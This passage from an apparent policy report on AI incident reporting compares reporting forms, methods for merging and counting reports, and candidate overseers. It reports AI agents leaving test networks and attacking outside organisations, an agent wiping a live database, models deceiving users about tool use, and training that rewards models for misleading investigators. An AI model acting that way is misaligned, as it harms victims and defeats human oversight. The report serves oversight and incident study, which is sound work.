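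Only seven of the OECD's fields are mandatory, so a valid report can leave out which AI system was involved, who made it, and when and where the event took place. This lets victims report an event they don't fully understand, but an overseer would struggle to match such a report with any other. By contrast, the form from Sidhu and colleagues requires a name and version for every AI system listed, with no "unknown" option for either. Hugging Face would have had trouble completing it while it didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The form also requires the reporter's full name, which could deter employees from reporting.

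The forms also treat causes differently. On the OECD's form, reporters state from the start whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether human error or misuse played a part. Sidhu and colleagues first ask for a description of what the system did, without explanations, and then for suspected causes. Their order is better for a first report because causes can take weeks to establish, as they did when OpenAI and METR investigated why agents had attacked Hugging Face. The OECD's categories are easier to count once somebody has investigated the incident.

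Neither form was designed to combine reports about the same event from several organisations. For that, both need more fields:

- the registry's ID for the exact configuration, if known
- the test environment and the company that ran it, if the event began in a test
- exact times, with time zones
- traces that could identify the event, such as network addresses, account names and file hashes
- who or what first detected the event, and when the victims were told
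- links to other people's reports of the same event
- who may see each field.

A victim could leave most of these blank. A developer usually has the information in its logs and should have to supply it.

### Three reports of one event

Suppose an AI agent leaves a test network in the United States and enters an Australian shop's customer database. The developer, the company that ran the test and the shop each file a report that rates the incident's severity on the OECD's scale.

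| | Developer | Tester | Shop | Merged record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | "HR-3" | "Heron 4 Preview" | Unknown agent | One configuration, with both names as aliases |
| Time | 3 March, 14:05 UTC | 3 March, 09:31 in New York | 4 March, 01:12 in Sydney | 3 March (UTC): agent leaves the network at 14:05, enters the database at 14:12 and sets off an alert at 14:31 |
| Customer records copied | None found | Unknown | 1,400 | Disputed: none (developer) or 1,400 (shop); overseer has requested logs |
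| Severity | Hazard | Incident | Serious incident | Incident (provisional), with all three ratings kept |
| Suspected cause | Fault in the test network | Agent ignored its instructions | Stolen password | All three possible; they could have acted together |
| Count | 1 report | 1 report | 1 report | 3 reports, 1 event, 1 victim |

The reports' descriptions may share few words, so software that looks for similar text could miss the match. Exact traces are more reliable. The developer and the tester give the same run number, and the shop's logs contain a network address and an account name that also appear in the developer's logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed their own connection in much the same way.

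Two of the conflicts are only apparent. The registry shows that "HR-3" and "Heron 4 Preview" are the same configuration. The three times, converted to one time zone, are different moments in the same half-hour.

The developer and the shop really do disagree about the copied records, so the merged record should keep both figures, name the party that gave each, and add a third if one can be obtained from the logs. If the overseer chose one figure or averaged the two, the dispute would look settled when it wasn't.

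The severity ratings differ partly because of that dispute. The overseer needs its own rule, for example that any uninvited entry into an outsider's database is at least an "incident". The overseer can raise the rating if the shop's figure proves correct. Keeping the original ratings is also useful, because a developer that regularly rates incidents lower than its victims do may be playing them down.

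#### Duplicates and repeats

Merging reports of two separate events hides one of them, and failing to merge two reports of the same event counts it twice. The overseer should therefore link reports rather than delete any, and mark each link as confirmed or possible. If it has 100 reports and 20 are possible duplicates of others, it can say that there were between 80 and 100 events. Software can suggest links, but a person should confirm those that involve serious harm.

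Counting events that share a cause is a separate problem. If the fault in the test network had let three developers' agents enter three shops, there would be three events with one cause. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. An overseer can avoid choosing by publishing separate counts of causes, events and victims. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to assess related IT incidents together if they share a root cause.

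### Confidentiality

A merged record can contain one company's safeguards, another's test questions and a third's customer data, so companies will object to sharing it, with good reason. But an overseer can't delete everything sensitive, because investigators need some of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, which could help explain why an incident happened but is usually missing from voluntary public databases.

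The overseer can keep one record and give different readers different parts of it. Investigators would see the full logs. Other developers would see how the agent got out, which safeguard failed and how to test for the same weakness, but not the shop's data or the original model's reasoning. The public would see the date, the model, the severity and any unresolved dispute. If the agent exploited a software flaw, the overseer should delay publishing the method until the flaw is fixed.

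Removing names provides limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. There are also so few frontier developers that readers could probably guess who made "an unnamed model released in September". Companies should assume that rivals will recognise their incidents, and the overseer shouldn't promise them anonymity.

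A central store of unfixed weaknesses would also attract attackers. To reduce this risk, companies could keep their own raw logs, under a duty to preserve them, and the shared system could hold only the extracts needed for matching and analysis. But a company under suspicion would then control the evidence, so for the worst incidents the overseer should take its own copy at once.

### Incident rates

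To compare models, an overseer has to adjust the number of reports for how much people use each model and how many of its failures the developer notices. Suppose that model X has 40 reports and model Y has 10:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Use, in agent-hours | 1,000 million | 50 million |
| Reports per million agent-hours | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Share of events the developer detects | 80% | 20% |
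| Estimated number of events | 50 | 50 |
| Estimated events per million agent-hours | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The last row comes from a simple formula:

event rate = reports / (share detected × agent-hours)

X has four times as many reports as Y. Adjusted for use, Y's report rate is five times as high as X's. After also adjusting for the share of incidents each developer detects, Y's incident rate is 20 times as high. A public ranking based on the number of reports would rank Y as safer and reward its developer for failing to notice most of Y's incidents.

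The result depends heavily on the detection figures. If X's developer detected 20% of events and Y's detected 80%, the estimated rates would be 0.2 and 0.25, which are almost the same. The correction applies only to events the developer detected itself, so if victims had reported some of Y's ten events, dividing all ten by 20% would exaggerate Y's rate.

An overseer can use a drill to estimate the share of events that a developer misses, which can't be observed directly. The overseer stages harmless incidents without warning the monitoring team and counts how many the team finds. If Y's developer caught 10 of 50 staged incidents, its detection rate would probably be between 11% and 33% (a 95% interval). Y's event rate would then be between about 0.6 and 1.8 per million agent-hours. Chance variation in Y's count of only ten reports would widen that range. Staged incidents may also be easier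 to spot than real ones, which would make the true rate higher.

#### Who holds the usage data

A developer knows how much people use the models it runs on its own servers. When customers reach a model through a cloud company, that company has some of the usage figures. The businesses that build agents know what the agents were doing. Nobody knows the total usage of an open-weight model, because people can run private copies. The short incident forms required by California, New York and Illinois don't include usage figures, so those states couldn't use them to calculate incident rates.

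An overseer could require developers to report agent-hours for each configuration every quarter. It would need to define the unit so that 100 agents working for one hour always count as 100 agent-hours. It should also separate kinds of use, since an hour of testing hacking skills is likely to be riskier than an hour of editing documents. Companies may consider the exact figures trade secrets, but the overseer could keep them confidential and publish only the rates or broad usage bands.

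### Lessons from nine industries

Other industries have collected incident reports for decades. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim compare US systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
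| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone accountable for it |
| Who reports and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, their staff, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss, harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
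| What happens afterwards | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

Wei and Heim found that incident reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People are less likely to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them, so a government that wants both may need two systems.

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA runs the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power over airlines and can guarantee anonymity and offer some legal protection. Wei and Heim call the reporting system the gold standard for a voluntary system run by a non-regulator. They add that a regulator may not want to hear about incidents that reflect badly on its own work. In the nine industries, mandatory reports usually go to regulators, but voluntary systems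 for learning often work better when someone else runs them.

Pesticides can harm farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the crops, so information about the harm comes from doctors, poison control centres, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies. AI can also cause harm far from the company that made the model, and Wei and Heim recommend separate reporting channels for the different groups likely to notice it. Every extra channel will produce more reports of the same events, which makes it more important to match those reports well.

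A database also needs cooperation from industry and government. The US directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. Independent AI databases lack this support. Eight of the nine industries have other reporting systems alongside or instead of independent databases.

These lessons are useful but don't prove that any design prevents accidents. Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting, so their comparison can't show how often similar systems fail. Some features also may not carry over to AI, such as NASA's promise of anonymity to pilots who report mistakes. That promise would be much harder to keep for a frontier developer, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few such companies, and a developer may face a lawsuit worth billions. It could still work for the developer's staff.

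### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The technology industry has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system modelled partly on NASA's. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat worked on it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would notify anyone affected and review everything that contributed to the event, including the model, its tools, human decisions and suppliers. It would also look for safeguards that keep failing. It could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other organisations to use. This would provide feedback, the last step of aggregation, which the OECD's form was not designed to provide.

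Joining would be voluntary, but Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would have to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a member would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, security permitting. The victims in the best-known cases of 2026, such as Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare agency, were attacked as outsiders rather than as customers. In its announcement, the Linux Foundation promises "timely notification" for affected organisations but gives no number of hours, so the final rules should set a deadline for outsiders too.

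SAFE's largest gap in August was its membership. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that the Open Secure AI Alliance had grown from about two dozen members to more than 120 in a week, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Without them, the exchange could collect reports from victims and security companies but would often lack the logs needed to explain why an agent acted. In early September, the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so there were no results to judge.

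TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* objects that companies will not report incidents because the draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact. The logs a company preserves for SAFE could end up in a victim's lawsuit. In aviation, by contrast, TinyFish says people have filed more than a million reports because NASA protects those who report.

This is a serious problem for near misses, which a company could otherwise keep to itself. It matters less for incidents with a known victim, who can usually demand the logs in court anyway. Barring courts from using the report itself as evidence would also help, but SAFE would need lawmakers to create that protection.

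Companies can also share warnings that don't amount to incident reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes formal reporting from voluntary information sharing, in which a developer might brief an agency on a new threat or early test results. Voluntary sharing can be faster and more candid than formal reporting. But an overseer can't calculate a rate from informal briefings, because it doesn't know what companies chose to leave out.

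### FLARE-AI's common form

A researcher who finds a flaw affecting several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. The form accepts reports of incidents and of flaws that haven't yet caused harm.

The researchers first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used different categories of harm. To identify the model, most asked only for its name, although developers said they also need the version, the location and how the person reached the model. The researchers found little sign that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

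FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which fields appear next. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to specialist authorities and stops, because even possessing or sending such material as evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, the form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are required. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to chosen developers, agencies and databases in a format that software can read. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, which avoids creating another central target for hackers.

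Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had already found. The team changed the form in response to their complaints, which included ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options. These sessions are good evidence that the form became easier to use, but the team has yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. A fair test would give some reporters FLARE-AI and others the existing forms, then compare how many finish a report and how quickly developers respond.

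Sending one report to many places also creates duplicates. If five databases receive it and each assigns its own number, an overseer who later combines them could count one incident as five. The report needs one permanent ID that every recipient keeps. Using FLARE-AI doesn't meet legal reporting duties, because it doesn't produce reports in the format that particular regulators require, though its code could be extended to do so.

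### When to alert other countries

Some incidents need a response from more than one government. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which:

1. Did AI contribute to the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
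4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale from 1 to 5?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it caused permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries may have?

There are three possible results: "escalate" for events that need international coordination, "alert" for events that call for support or shared information, and "discard". The third criterion leads to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. A developer may see a model help with a weapon but cannot know what the user does next, so waiting for proof of harm could mean acting too late. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox.

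Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked well for single, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well when many small harms added up. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, so a system that rated them one at a time would miss the scale of the harm. The fourth criterion lets an overseer assess them together.

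But grouping the images didn't fully solve the problem. Escalation for severity requires level 4, and the researchers report that the deepfakes didn't reach it in any single category. The deepfakes scored 3 in several categories, but the written scale has no rule for combining scores. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended on the researchers' judgement, and another team might have decided differently. The researchers also designed the criteria and chose the ten cases themselves. A better test would ask several governments to classify the same cases independently, especially if many minor incidents were included to measure false alarms.

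In the example of the Australian shop, an agent left its test network and caused harm in another country. If "the developer lost control" covers every agent that escapes a test, the event would go straight to escalation, as would many trivial ones. If the phrase covers only agents that the developer can't stop, an alert would be more appropriate. Governments would have to agree on what the phrase means before the criteria could produce consistent results.

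Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused these signs. But if an overseer treated the total as an incident, the alert would never switch off, and if it waited for a single dramatic event, it could miss a steady increase.

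They suggest borrowing a method from banks, which track fraud losses and act when the losses exceed a set limit. An overseer would similarly respond to an abnormal change in the rate or severity of harm. To compare companies this way, it would need them all to use the same definitions. OpenAI measures signs of mental-health emergencies, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude. These measures overlap, but nobody can yet combine them into one rate.

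## Joining the records and deciding who runs them

After matching incident reports to one another, an overseer can link them to the registry entry and test results of the model involved. It could then see whether an earlier test gave any warning, which related models might fail the same way and whether a fix worked.

### One model from registration to retest

Suppose a developer registers a coding model called Kestrel 2. The registry lists one set of weights with two configurations, one for the public and one with relaxed safeguards for vetted customers. It also lists Kestrel 2 Code, which the developer made by training the same weights further. Before the release, a government institute tests whether the public configuration destroys data outside its task. The model does this in 1 of 500 runs, and the institute files the result under that configuration's ID.

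Two months later, a shop reports that a "Kestrel 2" agent wiped its customer database while running routine software tests. The tests had used the live database instead of a copy. The overseer gets the configuration's ID from the developer's logs and uses it to find the institute's result. None of the institute's 500 runs involved a live database that software tests could damage, so the result was accurate but didn't cover this hazard.

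The overseer then rebuilds the situation offline, along with a control in which the software tests use a temporary database and everything else stays the same. It runs each version 30 times on the related models and on a rival developer's model:

| Model | Data lost with live database | Data lost in control |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel 2, public | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Kestrel 2, relaxed safeguards | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
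| Kestrel 2 Code | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Rival's model | 12 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Kestrel 2, public, after a fix | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The safeguards make little difference, but the extra training seems to have helped. The rival's model fails about as often as Kestrel 2, so the overseer should warn every developer. The fix clearly works in this scenario, but after only 30 runs the true failure rate could be as high as 17%. The overseer also needs to try new scenarios, in case the developer trained the model on this one.

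These numbers are invented, but the method exists. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to rebuild 96 reported incidents, each with a control that lacks only the cause blamed in the report. They measure the effect of that cause as a difference:

effect = harm rate with the cause − harm rate without it

The effect is 47 percentage points for the public version of Kestrel 2. When the researchers rebuilt the Replit incident, current models wiped the live data in about half the sessions but in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all the rebuilt incidents, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. Rerunning the collection on a new model costs $0.54 to $47.

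The researchers also used the rebuilt incidents to test a fix. When a warning that named the hazard followed each tool's output, all five models caused less harm. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%.

Every incident session contained the hazard, so these rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The researchers also lacked the companies' logs, so they used neutral defaults for missing details such as an agent's original instructions. A successful rebuild therefore shows that the suspected cause can produce the harm, but not that it did so in the original event.

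### Existing and missing links

Researchers have already joined some of the other records. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's AIM into a set of 9,001 incidents and compared it with the securities filings of 328 companies. They checked whether the company had ever disclosed that type of risk, whereas Chincholikar and Chawla looked for mentions of the incident itself. For half of the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after them, the company had never disclosed it. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on.

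Another study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), linked 320 AIID incidents to 47 AI vendors and compared the incidents with the vendors' policies on reporting flaws. Both studies link incidents to companies, so they can be used to examine a company's disclosures but not to identify which model failed. Some datasets don't record the company either. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) describes 1,331 incidents involving children and leaves coding the providers to future work.

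| Link | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Between incident databases | Allmendinger and colleagues' merged set | A permanent ID that every database keeps |
| Incident to company | Research matches for hundreds of incidents | An identifiable company in many records |
| Incident to repeatable test | Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents | Rebuilds that use developers' logs |
| Test result to model | Every Eval Ever, mostly by model name | A registry ID for the configuration |
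| Incident to configuration | A few investigated cases | The configuration's ID in routine reports |
| Incident to amount of use | Rough estimates for whole technologies | Developers' figures for each configuration |

Without an ID, an overseer can still search for similar cases. *RiskLens* (2026) uses structured descriptions of incidents and products to recommend past cases that may be relevant to a new product. This helps developers notice overlooked risks, but similar descriptions don't show that the same model was responsible.

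### Agreement and conflict between the kinds of evidence

Some of the joined records will appear to conflict. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks for agents and found three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. But it resisted only 32% of attacks on InjecAgent and recognised only 4% of the harmless records on R-Judge as harmless. The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so all three results can be correct.

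Small samples can also produce false patterns. Across seven models, doing well on AgentHarm seemed to go with doing badly on R-Judge (rank correlation −0.64), but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The clearest agreement was between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test (0.72), both of which measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

Company grades conflict for similar reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. The paper covers only companies' written safety frameworks, which are one of the index's six domains.

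The grades in the summer 2026 index only partly match the reported incidents. xAI's F fits the reported misuse of Grok, but the two top-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed some of the year's most serious agent incidents. They also searched their records more thoroughly than most, so this doesn't prove that the grades were wrong. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns readers not to treat the grades as certificates of how safely individual models work.

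### Whether scores or grades predict incidents

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether test scores or company grades predict incidents across developers. The closest is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the final answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, such as deceiving a user about the use of tools. After the release, the researchers counted misbehaviour in real conversations in the same way.

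When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. This is good evidence that realistic tests predict ordinary misbehaviour better than deliberately hard ones.

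The predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91, but even a crude forecast would produce a high correlation because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It also predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 conversations, when the actual rate was 35.2.

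The study covers one developer and excludes its coding agents and business customers. It also measures misbehaviour in answers, which may not harm anyone. Outsiders could still use the method, because public chat collections gave weaker but informative predictions. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents this as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models under realistic conditions.

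Ordinary benchmark scores probably wouldn't predict incidents well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict behaviour in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, notes that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), staff at AI companies said that the safety evaluations they rely on for important decisions don't include published benchmarks.

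#### The data a study would need

A study could start from a simple model:

expected reports = use × share detected × e^(a + b × safety score)

The terms for use and detection make the same corrections as in the incident-rate formula, and the study would estimate a and b from the data. If b is negative, models with higher safety scores have fewer incidents for the same amount of use. For each configuration, researchers would need a pre-release score, the agent-hours of use, an estimate of the share of incidents detected and a count of incidents over a fixed period, all under the same definitions.

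A study would need about 85 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. With only the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, it could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.8. Adding several models from each company helps less than the larger count suggests, because models from the same company share staff, training methods and safeguards.

A useful test might also seem useless in such a study, because if a developer fixes every model that scores badly, the bad scores won't lead to incidents. Researchers would therefore have to use the score of the configuration that the developer released. Severe incidents may be too rare to study. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that self-driving cars need hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe outcomes. For AI agents, researchers would probably have to start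 with near misses and minor harms, then check whether these are related to severe harms.

### Who could run the system

#### Government bodies

The best argument for a government body is its legal power. Anthropic decided not to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), and Britain's voluntary system could not require it to. A government can require reports, protect secrets and fine companies that lie. The EU AI Office and the agencies in California, New York and Illinois already have some of these powers. NIST's centre, CAISI, depends largely on companies' cooperation, and federal bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

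Money is a serious limit. Delo puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million and AISI's at almost $90 million, although US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. IFP, a US think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67 million to $155 million a year for an enlarged centre, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. The table divides these budgets by 32, the median forecast for the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide in 2026.

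| Budget | Per year | Per new model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $15 million | $0.5 million |
| CAISI, as IFP recommends | At least $84 million | At least $2.6 million |
| CAISI, as FAS recommends | $67–155 million | $2.1–4.8 million |
| AISI | Almost $90 million | $2.8 million |

These bodies also do other work, and many of the 32 models won't need full tests. Even so, half a million dollars would cover fewer than three comparisons of rare failures on AISI's hardened cyber range, at about $190,000 each. CAISI's whole annual budget would pay for at most 30 days of OpenAI's search through its old records.

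#### An industry exchange

Developers have the logs and the staff who understand them. They could warn one another within hours, in any country, without waiting for legislation. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would carry such warnings about security incidents. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models.

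However, that agreement would cover only commercially available models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on an unreleased one. An exchange also can't force companies to join, and its members may be reluctant to publish results that embarrass them all.

#### Independent and academic hosts

An independent host doesn't sell models or answer to a minister, so it can publish unwelcome findings. It can also test open-weight models from any country, including China, without asking permission. AIID, Every Eval Ever and METR show that outsiders can do much of the technical work.

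Outside evaluators' main weakness is their limited access to developers' internal work. Embedding them in the companies could reduce this problem. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that organisations such as METR should have continuing, employee-like access to developers' systems, training and safety practices. Evaluators could then see unreleased models and ask staff about a warning while they still remember it. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may become too sympathetic to it, and a company that invites them can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did after METR's 11-week investigation. A law should therefore guarantee evaluators' access and their right to report serious concerns to a regulator.

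Somebody also has to decide who is qualified to do this work. A public register of auditors could list their skills, funding and clients, and remove those who hide a conflict of interest. Fladgate reports that Governor Newsom signed an order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI companies in California, and gave an expert group two months to recommend stronger safety laws. California could include a register in that review. A register would be especially useful in Illinois, where annual audits become mandatory in 2028. It wouldn't guarantee good audits, since a qualified auditor can still do poor work for a client that pays well.

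#### An international body

AI agents can cause harm in another country within minutes, as happened to Australia, and a national agency has little power over foreign developers. An international body could give every government the same warning. Of these options, it is also the only one that could combine American and Chinese officials' records.

The nearest thing to it is an incident channel between the United States and China. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were creating a direct line to notify each other quickly of serious incidents, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop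 Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal on 12 November.

A channel between the U.S. and Chinese governments is of little use if neither has information to send. Delo argues that leading companies in both countries don't give their governments the necessary information. In China, several agencies share the oversight of AI, and many of the best experts work at institutes that can't demand access to companies' models or logs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without capable agencies, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea. Such meetings are a realistic way to start, because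 officials can practise with minor incidents before a crisis.

#### Comparing the options

| | Government body | Industry exchange | Independent host | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Strong where a law grants it | Contracts with members | None | Whatever governments grant |
| Access | Compulsory or by agreement | Members' logs | Public data, or by invitation | Whatever governments share |
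| Technical skill | Strong at AISI, limited by budgets elsewhere | Strongest | Strong in a few groups | Borrowed from national institutes |
| Independence | From companies, but not from politics | Weakest | Strongest, if its funding is independent | From companies, but not from governments |
| Security | Can handle classified material | Secrets may reach rivals | Hard to fund | More governments, so more possible leaks |
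| Chinese developers | Those that sell in its market | Those that join | Public evidence only | Best, if China takes part |
| Open-weight models | Can test the originals | Only if their developers join | Can test the originals | Through national institutes |

No option is best at everything, so it makes sense to divide the work. A government body should hold the registry and the compulsory reports, because only a government can require them. Independent groups should keep the public records and repeat important tests. An exchange can share fixes among developers, and an international channel can pass on warnings. None of them can see what people do with private copies of an open-weight model.

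### The antitrust dispute

An exchange requires rivals to cooperate, which can break competition law. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to cover some safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks the combination could protect the largest companies from competition. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected on similar grounds.

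OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had already worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to talk about it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division also thinks existing law leaves room for such work, and has invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Supporters of a waiver can point out that a company's lawyers may block even useful cooperation if the law is unclear. The department is reportedly considering new guidance.

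The dispute matters much less for incident reports than for a coordinated slowdown. In 2014, US antitrust authorities said that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they left out prices, output and business plans. An exchange of attack methods, failed safeguards and test scenarios fits this description well. An agreement to delay models doesn't, because a court could treat it as rivals restricting output. By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). An incident exchange shouldn't wait for a decision on that request. It could keep release dates out of its records and ask the Justice Department to review its rules in advance.

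### Design disputes

#### One database or several linked ones

A single database lets one team apply the same definitions to every report, find duplicates and notice when incidents at several companies have the same cause. But it would also give hackers one very valuable target, and a single political decision could close it or change its rules.

Linked databases avoid this and let each host specialise. However, someone has to create the links. McGregor hoped for a network of databases around AIID, but it didn't form on its own. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases afterwards, but they had to screen AIM's reports and recode every incident. A good compromise would be a small central index that holds only IDs, dates and links, while the detailed records stay with their hosts. Governments would have to require its IDs in official reports, or databases probably wouldn't adopt it.

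#### Public or confidential

Public records put pressure on companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, which had fewer injuries once the law required operators to disclose their safety records to investors. Companies are also unlikely to publish their failures voluntarily, since fewer than 2% of the incidents in the study came from the companies themselves.

Confidentiality encourages candid reports, as it does in aviation. It matters most for near misses and for reports by individual employees, but outsiders who suffer serious harm need to know what happened to them. An overseer could publish the date of every serious incident and the model involved, but only totals for near misses.

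#### How much triage to leave to AI

Overseers will need AI to sort incident reports, because no agency can read them all. Allmendinger and colleagues checked their language model against a person on 100 incidents, and the two agreed closely (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

But a model can label a report correctly even when the report is wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of 253 incident records after checking their sources. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Matias and Zhang add that training can reward models for misleading the people who investigate them, and they say science has no reliable way to minimise this yet.

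Rare mistakes are also hard to find afterwards. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports are serious, and an AI system passes 1,000 reports to people, including 95 of the serious ones. If staff check a random 5% of the 9,000 it rejected, they have only about a 23% chance of finding any of the five serious reports it missed. A more effective check would be to have another developer's model read every rejected report and send people any it considers serious.

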